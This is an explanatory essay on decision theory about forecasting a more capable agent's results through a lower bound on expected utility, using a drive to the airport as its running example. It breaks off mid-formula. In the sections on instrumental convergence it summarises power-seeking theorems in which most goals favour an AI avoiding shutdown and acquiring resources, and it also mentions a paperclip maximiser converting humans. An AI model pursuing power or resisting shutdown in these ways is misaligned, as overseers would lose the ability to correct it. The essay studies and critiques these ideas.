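# Forecasting a smarter agent's results by a lower bound on its expected utility

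## What can be known about an agent that is too clever to predict

Someone who cannot predict what a more capable agent will do may still be able to predict how well it will do. The topic belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and it matters for artificial intelligence because some programs already outplay the people who wrote them. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines visiting a distant city and being driven to the airport by a local friend. He cannot predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he expects to reach the airport. With a flight leaving soon, he would not have got into the car otherwise. He would expect the same arrival if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.

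Forecasters usually start from the present state and run a model forward, as an astronomer does when calculating where the planets will be, so they work out the intermediate states before the final one. Some problems allow a shortcut. If a coin shows heads and turns over once a minute, we can tell that it will show heads again after a hundred minutes without picturing each turn. But the same shortcut would also give the face after thirty-seven minutes, whereas the passenger can predict only his destination and nothing before it. He doesn't need to know the starting point either, only that the friend driving him wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

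The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it chose them and that it would play to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, uses the term for being unsure of an agent's actions but fairly sure of their result. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a chess program gets stronger, its opponent becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

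A belief about skill can have content even if it doesn't change anyone's guess about the next move. Yudkowsky, a weak player by his own account, can only guess Kasparov's move by looking for the best move he can see himself. He would guess the same way, and arrive at the same move, for "Mr. G", an imaginary grandmaster a class below Kasparov. He distinguishes the two players by the probability he gives to Kasparov winning when they meet. That prediction is vague, since it covers a vast number of final positions, but a loss by Kasparov would count against it.

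Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post disagreed. One pointed out that a pinball's path is also very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole, and nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Its owner can predict the temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Both are right that a predictable end to an unpredictable path doesn't prove intelligence, but the pinball seems the weaker comparison. As a further commenter replied, anyone who knew the probability of each bounce could work out from those alone that the ball reaches the bottom, whereas a forecaster's probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves don't give him the result of the game unless he adds that Kasparov is trying to win. The thermostat is closer because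 its actions also depend on its goal. But its owner knows how it works and, given the weather, could predict every click. He couldn't do that with an agent smarter than he is, so he needs another way to predict how well it will do.

### The rule

Suppose Alice is driving Bob to the airport to catch a flight. Alice is the agent, and Bob is the reasoner, who wants to forecast her results but cannot predict her actions. She can take the bridge or the ring road. The bridge route gets them there on time with probability 0.95 if the bridge is open and 0.20 if it is closed. The ring road gets them there on time with probability 0.80 either way. Bob thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the bridge is open.

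To compare plans, Bob needs a measure, called utility, of how good each possible outcome is by Alice's goal. A plan's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Alice wants Bob to catch his flight, so catching it can count as 1 and missing it as 0. A plan's expected utility is then the probability that it gets them there on time. By Bob's beliefs, this is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.725 for the bridge and 0.80 for the ring road, so in Alice's place he would take the ring road.

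Being "in Alice's place" means having her resources, her available actions and her circumstances, including what others believe about her. If the guard on a private road knows Alice and would let her through, Bob may count that road among her options, even though the guard would turn Bob away.

The rule is that Bob expects Alice to do at least as well, by her own goal, as the best plan that he can find for her position. In symbols, let *U* be the utility of the outcome by Alice's goal, and let E stand for an average taken with Bob's probabilities. For any plan *p*, E[*U* | *p*] is the expected utility if someone in Alice's position carries out *p*. Then:

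*v* = the largest value of E[*U* | *p*] among all the plans *p* that Bob can find

E[*U*] ≥ *v*

Here E[*U*] is the utility Bob expects from whatever Alice does, and *v* is its lower bound. For the drive, *v* is 0.80, so Bob should put a probability of at least 0.80 on catching his flight, though he cannot predict whether the car will cross the bridge.

The bound is on an average, so it doesn't guarantee that Bob will catch his flight on a particular morning. If 0.80 is exactly right, he misses one such flight in five, so one missed flight is weak evidence that he was wrong. The bound also sets no upper limit, since Alice may know a third road. It combines her utilities with his probabilities because Bob has no access to her probabilities and can't infer what she is trying to do from his own goals. If Alice secretly wanted him to miss the flight, and he knew it, the same reasoning would give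 him a lower bound on the probability of missing it.

The rule also justifies less confidence than the intuitions behind it suggest. If Bob took Kasparov's seat against Mr. G, the best plan he could find would almost certainly lose, so *v* would be close to zero and he could learn almost nothing about the game from the rule. His confidence in Kasparov has to come from Kasparov's record. A textbook chapter, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), describes a similar case, in which the owner of a chess program that has beaten all his friends wants to bet his life savings on it against Magnus Carlsen. Knowing that the program plays at least as well as he does gives him no reason to take that bet. The rule covers only the part of a forecast that follows from the agent's doing no worse than the reasoner would in its position. That part is very useful when the reasoner can already see a good plan, as Bob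 can on the way to the airport.

### Why exact prediction fails, and where it does not

If Bob could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every chess position, he could make those moves himself and play as well as Deep Blue. He does not play that well, so he cannot predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this to say that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the same argument as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which it defines as a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could accurately predict such a system's decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as it is, which contradicts the definition.

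This implies only that Bob goes wrong somewhere. Two chess players can differ greatly in strength and still choose the same move in most positions, because one better move at the right moment can decide a game. Even a weak player can foresee that a world champion will not allow checkmate on the next move, and that he is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the pawn in front of the king's knight. When only one move is legal, a beginner can predict it with certainty. Yampolskiy rules out predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently", but he allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance. So Bob may be right about most of Alice's turns, but he cannot count on being right about the ones that make her the better driver.

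The argument also assumes that knowing a move is enough to be able to make it. This is true in chess but not in tennis, where a spectator who correctly predicted a champion's every stroke would still lose to her. Conversely, exact prediction can require more than equal skill. To predict Kasparov perfectly, Bob would have to foresee his mistakes as well as his good moves, which is a problem of psychology more than of chess.

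A reader of the Arbital page on Vinge's Principle asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through all its computations on paper. In principle someone could. The page limits its claim about chess programs to prediction "without machine aid", which rules out running a second copy but not, strictly, calculating by hand. A better reply is that a Bob with enough paper and unlimited time for each move could also play as well as Deep Blue, so he could predict its moves only because he was no longer the weaker player. Whether Bob can predict Alice therefore depends on how much time and computing power he has before she acts, and a hand calculation that takes a lifetime for each move would finish too late to be useful.

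In a very simple game, a smarter agent has no advantage over anyone who already knows the best moves. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* uses the example of tic-tac-toe. Every state of the board has a best move, or a set of equally good ones, and most adults who have played a few games know them. Bob may not know which of several equally good moves Alice will pick, but her choice among them doesn't matter. The lower bound is as tight as it can be in such a game, because the best plan Bob can find earns a draw against a perfect opponent, and nobody could earn more.

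AISafety.info calls a domain rich if its space of strategies is too large or irregular for us to find the best ones, as in chess, or if what we know about how it works sets no absolute limit on what an agent could achieve, as in geopolitics. Whether a domain is rich can depend on where we draw its boundaries. *Logical game* contrasts chess as an abstract set of rules with chess in the real world, where a player might bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or secretly rearrange the board. Tic-tac-toe across a real table also allows such moves, so Bob knows the best play only for an idealised version with nothing but the grid and the two players.

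### From Vinge's supermen to the rule

Vinge encountered this problem as a fiction writer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls that in 1962 he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His plot included an experiment on a chimpanzee, and he wrote the chimpanzee's story first. *Analog* published it in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!". He never wrote the "important" story, the one with the human hero. He once tried something similar, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

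Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces this recollection from Vinge's 1987 collection *True Names... and Other Dangers*, along with his moral that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile. Yudkowsky rephrases this as the rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think. Authors can cheat a little by planting the means of a solution in earlier chapters, choosing only puzzles that the hero can solve, or decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. The novelist Larry Niven notes that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. As with the slow copy, an author can make a character faster by taking longer over the writing, but that does not give the character better thoughts than the author's own.

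By 1993 Vinge was applying the idea to the real future, and in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he described science fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future". The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that the wall was so opaque. He argued that superintelligent beings would have great power to make the world fit their values, so anyone who could work out those values could predict a good deal about the resulting world. This approach already forecasts results from goals without forecasting actions, but it provides no bound and assumes that such beings would be powerful enough to get nearly everything they wanted.

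In *Expected Creative Surprises*, published on October 24, 2008, Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could predict a better player's exact moves would be at least as good a player, and observed that the result of the game is still predictable. The post about the airport was out by the 26th. The Arbital article on Vingean uncertainty, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* dates to 2015, later added the exception for simple, closed domains.

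Abram Demski's notion of Vingean agency is the version closest to the rule above. In it, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and possibly more. He need not share her goals, but he expects her actions to serve them at least as well as the best plan he can think of. The rule adds only the number *v* and the explicit mention of her position. *Meaning & Agency* (Demski, December 2023) builds on the notion by treating optimization as one type of Vingean agency.

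Vingean agency depends on both Alice and Bob. If Bob learns more or calculates better until he can follow everything Alice does, she is no longer a Vingean agent to him, and he can predict her step by step like any other mechanism. There are many intermediate cases, in which Alice knows some things that Bob does not and lacks some information that he has. Vingean agency can also depend on how much effort Bob wants to make. Someone who understands how ants find the food in his house could trace their route, but it is usually easier to assume that they will find it.

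## How the forecast is made, step by step

Bob first names Alice's goal and describes her position. He then finds the best plan he can for someone in that position, calculates the plan's expected utility, and uses that as the lower bound.

In the driving example, the first two steps establish that Alice wants Bob to catch his flight and that she has a car, two routes and a fixed amount of time. The ring road has an expected utility of 0.80 and the bridge 0.725, so the lower bound is 0.80 whichever route she takes.

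Missing a plan is a less serious mistake than counting one that Alice can't carry out. If Bob has never heard of the ring road, his best plan is the bridge and his bound falls to 0.725, which is weaker but still correct. He therefore doesn't have to find every plan before he makes a forecast. But if he remembers a ferry that would get them there with probability 0.95, and the ferry stopped running last year, his bound is too high. He can also overrate a plan that does exist. This becomes more likely as he compares more plans, because the one that comes out on top is often one he has overestimated. A few plans that he understands well may give him a safer bound than a long list of rough guesses.

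The bound also depends on Bob's beliefs about the roads. The two routes are equally good if the bridge is open with probability 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. Above that probability, the bridge is the better plan, and at 0.9 the bound rises to 0.875. Below it, the bound stays at 0.80 because the ring road doesn't depend on the bridge.

### From an average to a probability

On the drive, expected utility equals the probability of catching the flight, because the only two outcomes are worth 1 and 0. With more outcomes, expected utility doesn't directly give the probability of any event. If Bob expects an average utility of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the result might be 0.9 every time, or 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. But he can still work out a minimum probability for a fairly good result.

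Let *t* be a threshold below *v*, and let *p* be the probability that the utility is *t* or more. When it is, it can be at most 1. When it isn't, it is below *t*. So the average cannot be higher than it would be if every result in the first group were worth 1 and every result in the second were worth *t*:

E[*U*] ≤ *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *t*

By the rule, E[*U*] is at least *v*, so *v* ≤ *t* + *p*(1 − *t*). Subtracting *t* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *t* gives:

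*p* ≥ (*v* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

For *v* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.5, this is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If Bob expects a utility of at least 0.9, he should put a probability of at least 0.8 on a result of 0.5 or better. These numbers alone don't justify a higher figure, because an agent that gets 1 with probability 0.8 and just under 0.5 otherwise averages almost exactly 0.9. Higher thresholds give weaker guarantees. At *t* = 0.75 the probability is at least 0.6, and the lower bound falls to 0 as *t* approaches 0.9. The bound is a form of Markov's inequality, applied to how far the utility falls short of 1.

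If the agent has a best and a worst possible outcome, using a scale from 0 to 1 is only a convenience. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the same scale for an agent with a finite number of possible outcomes, whose utilities must have a highest and a lowest value. The derivation above uses only the top of the scale, so if the highest possible utility is *M* instead of 1, the probability is at least (*v* − *t*)/(*M* − *t*).

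The conversion fails if there is no highest possible utility. Suppose Bob expects an agent to make a million paperclips on average. It might have one chance in a million of making a trillion and otherwise make none. The average would be right, but Bob would almost certainly see no paperclips.

### Ruling out an action

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* applies this kind of reasoning to a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If someone predicts that it will do X, and we can think of an alternative, Y, that should yield more paperclips, we should expect it not to do X. If it does X anyway, either Y has a flaw we missed or X is better than it looks. Arbital recommends that we usually just answer that the AI wouldn't do X because Y would make more paperclips. If nobody had a good reason to predict X, dwelling on how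 it might turn out well would give it more attention than it deserves.

This answer doesn't commit us to predicting Y, since the AI may find a third strategy that beats both. Y must also be an option the AI has in the domain under discussion. If the question is which move a chess program will make, we can't rule out a move on the grounds that bribing the opponent would work better.

A lower bound on the agent's average results isn't quite enough to rule out X, because the agent could occasionally choose badly and still meet the bound if its other choices were good enough. We have to believe that the agent would choose X only if X were at least as good as Y. Arbital calls an agent instrumentally efficient if we can never expect to improve on its strategy, judged by the agent's own goals. In the discussion below the article, one commenter objects that very few arguments about superintelligence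 depend on efficiency. The person replying concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but defends it as a short answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will overlook something obvious. To answer them, we need only assume that the AI won't miss a Y that a person could find in five minutes.

We can confidently rule out an agent's choosing X over Y only if Y's advantage doesn't depend on something that the agent may know and we don't. Bob's figures favour the ring road for Alice's drive to the airport, but he shouldn't conclude that she will avoid the bridge. He thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the bridge is open. If she has heard the traffic news, she will take the bridge whenever it is open, so he should expect her to take it.

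### The time-machine picture

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* replaces the mind of a paperclip maximiser with a machine that has no thoughts or intentions. For every possible output, the machine looks into the future and counts the paperclips that would result, then produces the output that leads to the most. The metaphor is meant to discourage people from hoping to persuade a paperclip maximiser that it would get more paperclips by trading with humans than by turning them into paperclips. Nobody would try to persuade such a machine, so the remaining question is whether trade would produce more paperclips than every alternative.

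Arbital illustrates the same point with chess programs. A program from 1985 might lose to a fairly strong amateur, and a person could notice that it "likes to move its queen", meaning that it moves the queen more often than winning requires. By 2015, chess programs were so much better that an ordinary player without a computer could no longer find such habits. The only explanation of a move that still helped the player was that it probably led to a win. The time machine represents an agent whose choices, as far as we can tell, have no bias away from its goal.

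According to the article, the time machine picture is a poor guide to how much the agent can do. A time machine could break a 4096-bit encryption key at once by revealing which key worked. A superintelligence with limited computing power would have to find the key some other way, and might fail.

In the airport example, a time machine would get Bob to his flight whenever at least one of the two routes would have worked that morning. If delays on the two routes are independent, the probability of this is 0.99 when the bridge is open and 0.84 when it is closed, or 0.945 overall. Bob's reasons for trusting Alice support only the 0.80 figure, because even if she plans perfectly with what she knows, she may choose the ring road on a morning when a lorry is about to overturn there.

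### When the goal is uncertain

So far Bob has known what Alice wants, but even a small mistake about this can spoil the forecast. Suppose that, without Bob knowing it, avoiding the ring road is worth a tenth as much to Alice as getting him to his flight. If she had the same beliefs as Bob, the bridge would be worth 0.725 + 0.1 = 0.825 to her and the ring road 0.80, so she would take the bridge and he would catch his flight with probability 0.725. The rule still holds for Alice's total expected utility, which is 0.825 on a scale that now goes up to 1.1. Bob's mistake was to treat 0.80 as a lower bound on his chance of catching the flight.

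A more basic worry is that no utility function may fit the agent at all. Some people argue that capable AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. They start from a theorem about any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: it can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
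- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C if A were likely enough, and would keep B if C were likely enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

Such an agent behaves as if it had probabilities and utilities and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. The argument is that anyone could use a series of trades to guarantee a loss for an agent that broke one of these conditions, and that capable AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.

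Adam Bales rejects this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). First, nobody has found trades that guarantee a loss for an agent that breaks continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one, which may look foolish but doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every form of exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can leave a board preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if each director's preferences are consistent. Presumably few rivals can exploit this, or majority voting has benefits that make up for it. Making an AI perfectly consistent also takes a lot of computation, and developers could put the same effort into improving the system in other ways. Even a perfectly consistent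 system could still be exploited through fraud or threats.

His last objection is that "it maximises expected utility" predicts nothing until we limit what the agent might want, because any behaviour fits some utility function. If someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get an apple back, we can always suppose that he wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, even though his preferences seem inconsistent.

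This last objection matters most for Bob. If he infers Alice's goal from whatever she ends up doing, the rule will hold for every driver. Even if she circled the airport until the plane left, he could conclude that she wanted to circle the airport. He has to choose the goal beforehand, based on what Alice has told him or on earlier drives, and it must be one she could fail to achieve.

The other two objections are less serious. The rule only requires Alice to do at least as well as Bob's best plan, judged by a goal that he can state, so she doesn't have to maximise anything perfectly. Bales accepts that development may push AI systems towards behaving roughly like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often encounter. But if the agent is a board that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the board will prefer another option to whichever of the three Bob picks as the best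 plan, so he can't set *v* for a choice among them.

### Aims that serve many goals

A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's final goal may still be able to name things that would help with almost any goal. According to Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, several such things exist, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Common examples are survival and resources. Even if Bob didn't know where Alice was driving, he could expect her to keep petrol in the tank.

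Tarsney defends part of this thesis with a model of an agent that maximises expected utility. The model doesn't apply if no utility function fits the agent. The forecaster knows almost nothing about the agent's utilities. Tarsney assumes that every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same assignment with the outcomes swapped around, that every range of utilities is possible, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose one situation over another if the first leaves open everything the second does and more. If the first situation gives the agent more control over the outcomes in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1.

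This kind of prediction can fail when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first situation, where it can be sure of avoiding that outcome. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, where it gets what it wants with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. To predict the choice, we would need to know which kind of agent it is. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are this uncertain. He thinks the thesis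 is more useful for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the goal.

David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Knowing that an agent will pursue something useful also doesn't tell us how much of it the agent will try to get, or how much harm to others it will accept.

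Thorstad also criticises arguments that count possible goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simplified model, most ways of shuffling rewards among the possible states favour keeping more options open. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Most shufflings then favour entering Dreamland, although an agent that counts sheep forever is about as harmless as one that has shut down. If a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland and shutdown alike, counting states can't tell us much about its behaviour.

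A long list of bad options also doesn't make an agent likely to choose one. In Thorstad's example, he could help an old lady across the street, or he could rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values he gives these options would favour a crime, but his upbringing and moral understanding make those arrangements very unlikely. In an earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he makes a similar point about the people who build AI systems. We want to know how a system will behave given its designers' choices, and we can't learn that from a theorem that assumes almost nothing about those choices.

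These positions are compatible. Tarsney's results are for a forecaster who doesn't know the agent's goals, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Thorstad's objection is convincing against the prediction that Alice will take whatever would be useful to her, but much weaker against the prediction that she won't empty her tank for no reason. Even if Bob accepts this second prediction, he can't use it in place of her goal in his calculation. Knowing that she will keep petrol in the car doesn't tell him how to compare the bridge with the ring road, so he still has no value for *v*.

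### No prediction of the action and no upper limit

Even if Bob is right about Alice's goal, his best plan is only a standard of comparison. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives a reason to expect a much more capable agent to do something else. On a complex problem where more thinking keeps producing better solutions, the agent will consider possibilities that we didn't, and its best solution will probably be among them. If it also knows facts we don't know, we might not recognise the solution even if someone described it to us in advance. Someone from the eleventh century could study the blueprint of a modern air conditioner without realising that it would cool a room.

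The method gives no upper limit. Bob's bound rises each time he thinks of a better plan, but he can't rule out an even better one, however many he has considered. Arbital compares this to people in the tenth century trying to set a limit on the technology of the twentieth. They could safely have predicted that their descendants would grind corn at least as well as they did, but they knew too little about how the world works to say what their descendants would be unable to do.

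When we can set an upper limit, it comes from the task, as in tic-tac-toe. Likewise, no driver can get Bob to his flight with a probability above 1. Arbital adds problems where no feasible search can find the solution and anything short of it is no better than a random guess. An advanced agent might do no better than a person on these. Guessing a long encryption key is roughly like this if the cipher has no weakness, since a nearly correct key is as useless as any other wrong one. But the agent might also steal the key or bribe someone who has it, so the limit applies only to guessing. To set an upper limit that covers everything the agent might do, Bob would need to know something that holds for every strategy, including the ones he hasn't thought of.

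## Why more knowledge and more options should give at least as much

So far the lower bound has rested on the intuition that someone who knows more and can do more than Bob shouldn't end up with less. We can prove this for an ideal agent, who always chooses the plan with the highest expected utility.

Take the options first. Bob has found two routes, and the better one is worth 0.80. Suppose Alice also knows a private road. If it would get them to the airport on time with probability 0.50, she ignores it and still gets 0.80. If its probability is 0.85, she takes it and gets 0.85. In general, if a set of plans *B* contains every plan in a smaller set *A*, then:

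largest E[*U* | *p*] in *B* ≥ largest E[*U* | *p*] in *A*

This holds because anyone choosing from *B* can still choose the best plan in *A*.

### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof about knowledge in 1967. Suppose Alice can learn the answer to some question before she chooses a plan, and learning it costs her nothing. Let *e* be a possible answer and P(*e*) its probability. If she chooses without asking, she needs a single plan for all the answers, and the best she can expect is:

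max over *p* of Σ P(*e*) × E[*U* | *p*, *e*]

The sum runs over all the answers. If she asks first, she can pick a different plan for each answer, and before she hears it her expected utility is:

Σ P(*e*) × (max over *p* of E[*U* | *p*, *e*])

Whatever the answer is, the best plan given that answer is at least as good as the plan that was best without asking. So the average over all the answers is at least as high as what she would expect without asking. It is strictly higher if there is any chance of an answer that would make her switch to a better plan.

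On the drive, Alice takes the bridge if it is open and the ring road otherwise. Her expected utility is therefore 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905, which is 0.105 more than either of them could get without knowing whether the bridge is open. Bob can forecast 0.905 without knowing this himself, as long as he is sure that Alice knows.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. L. J. Savage also proved the result before Good, in 1954, for people who learn something for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended it to uncertain evidence. If Alice sees the bridge through fog, she may become more confident that it is open without being sure of anything. Free evidence like this doesn't lower her expected utility either.

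The arguments about options and about knowledge are closely related, because knowing more gives an agent more plans to choose from. Without information, Alice has two plans, the bridge (0.725) and the ring road (0.80). If she is going to find out whether the bridge is open, she has two more. She can take the bridge if it is open and the ring road if it isn't (0.905), or do the reverse (0.62). Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved that in games we can also always represent a player's extra strategies as extra information.

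Bob rarely knows exactly what Alice has found out. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision if and only if someone who has the first could imitate the second by adding noise to it.

Suppose one radio announcer is right with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, whether the bridge is open or closed. A listener could make the first announcer's reports exactly as unreliable as the second's by reversing each one with probability 0.375, since 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. The first announcer is therefore at least as useful as the second to everyone, whatever they have to decide. If Alice follows the first announcer's reports, she gets Bob to his flight with probability 0.8765. The second announcer's reports don't help her, because the bridge is the better route only if the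 probability that it is open is above 0.8, and that probability is only 0.78 even when he reports that it is open. She takes the ring road whatever he reports, and still gets Bob to his flight with probability 0.80. Game Theory 101, an online course that cites Blackwell, gives the intuition behind the result, which is that someone deciding alone can ignore information that doesn't help.

If neither source can be simulated from the other, each is better for some decisions. Bob can use the result without knowing Alice's goal or everything she has learnt, but her information has to include his. If she knows more about the bridge and he knows more about the ring road, the theorem doesn't establish who would choose better.

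Stated without conditions, Good's conclusion is false, as *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out before examining what the proof presupposes. To apply it to Alice, Bob has to assume that:

- she knows everything relevant that he knows
- she draws sound conclusions from her evidence and estimates the value of her plans well
- her extra knowledge and options cost her nothing, and nobody treats her worse for having them
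- she maximises expected utility, with one definite probability for each event.

The easiest of these to check is whether getting the information has a drawback. If Alice had to stop the car to phone someone about the bridge, and the delay lowered her chance of arriving on time by more than 0.105, she would do better to take the ring road without asking.

### Evidence that Alice lacks

An agent can be much more intelligent than another and still not know something the other knows. In Demski's account of Vingean agency, the more intelligent agent, Alice, knows everything Bob knows. A reader pointed out that Bob may have seen evidence that, as far as he knows, Alice hasn't. She might have inferred it from a pattern he is unaware of, but he shouldn't be confident that she has. Even an arbitrarily intelligent AI would have trouble working out certain facts about the world if it had never received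 any outside information.

The bound can then fail badly. Suppose Bob and Alice both initially think that the bridge is open with probability 0.9. Alice heads for the bridge, which at that point gives Bob a 0.875 chance of catching his flight. Bob then gets a text from a friend who can see that the bridge is closed. His best plan is now the ring road, so *v* is 0.80, but if Alice carries on to the bridge, his chance of catching the flight is only 0.20. She hasn't made a mistake, given what she knew. The 0.875 was an average over the bridge being open and being closed, and Bob now knows that it is closed.

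In the car, he can tell her about the closure. That may be impossible with an agent he can't reach or who wouldn't believe him, and he wouldn't want to inform an opponent. In those cases, he has to predict how the missing fact will affect the agent's choice. If he couldn't tell her about the closure but thought there was an even chance that she had heard about it from someone else, his forecast would be 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50. The bound was supposed to make predicting her actions unnecessary, but he only needs to do so where he has evidence she lacks.

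### Whose probabilities

The figure of 0.905 is an average over what Alice may have found out, weighted by Bob's probabilities. Her own estimate as she drives is 0.95 if she knows the bridge is open and 0.80 if she knows it is closed. Evidence can also mislead her on a particular morning. If she listens to the more reliable announcer, there is a probability of 0.03 that the bridge is closed and he reports that it is open, in which case she would have been better off with the radio off.

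Good's proof uses the probabilities of the person who is about to learn something. Bob is forecasting someone else's results, so he also has to believe that she will interpret her evidence properly. Suppose Alice listens to the announcer who is right with probability 0.6, and believes everything he reports. She knows everything Bob knows and has heard the report as well. By Bob's probabilities:

- the announcer correctly reports an open bridge with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and she then arrives on time with probability 0.95
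- he wrongly reports an open bridge with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and she then arrives on time with probability 0.20
- he reports a closed bridge with probability 0.46, and she then takes the ring road, with probability 0.80.

Together these come to 0.791, slightly less than the 0.80 she would have got by taking the ring road without listening. Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because Good assumed that people revise their probabilities correctly. So it isn't quite enough for Bob that Alice has more evidence. He needs what *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls total trust. He has it if he would prefer to make every decision with her probabilities instead of his own.

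### Errors in judging the options

Even with good evidence, Alice may misjudge how much her plans are worth, and extra options then give her more chances to choose badly. Suppose she knows that one option is certain to be worth 1. Ten others are worth 0, but she has to estimate their values. Her errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (their typical size) of 1. She picks the option with the highest estimate.

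She picks the good option only if all ten of the other estimates are below 1. Each is below 1 with probability 0.841, so the probability that all ten are below 1 is 0.841¹⁰, or about 0.18. Every other choice gets her 0, so her average result is also about 0.18. If the good option had been the only one, she would have got 1. She is also much too optimistic, because the estimate for the option she picks averages about 1.59.

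Better judgement helps, but Alice needs more of it as she considers more options. If her errors were half as large, she would average 0.79. With a hundred worthless options instead of ten, she would average 0.10 even with the smaller errors. This matters for forecasts about very capable agents, which are expected to do well partly because they consider options nobody else has thought of. If Alice considers ten times as many options as Bob and judges them no better, she could do worse than he would.

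Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the disappointment that follows when people choose the option with the highest estimate. In their simplest case, three options each have a true value of 0, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook passage according to which the disappointment with thirty options is about twice the standard deviation.

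The choice itself does no harm in that case, since all the options are equally good. When they differ, people can also choose the wrong one. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options with different true values, because a simulation error had made the disappointment look too small. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen with probability 0.73 and the average disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.98 and 0.07. So the curse matters most when the options are close in value, which is also when a wrong choice does less harm. The disappointment is greater in the case with ten worthless options because there are so many options.

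The curse can also make Bob's bound too high when he compares several plans. Suppose each of three plans would get him to his flight with probability 0.80, and his estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. His bound, the highest of the three estimates, will average about 0.84, so Alice could drive perfectly well and still fall short of it. *Winner’s Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a similar problem in statistics. Researchers often use a model to estimate how much a new policy would help, and the estimates tend to be too optimistic.

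Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as evidence about an option instead of as its value. The person choosing starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for what such options are worth, and combines it with the estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. If the prior is a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of *τ*, and the errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, the corrected value is:

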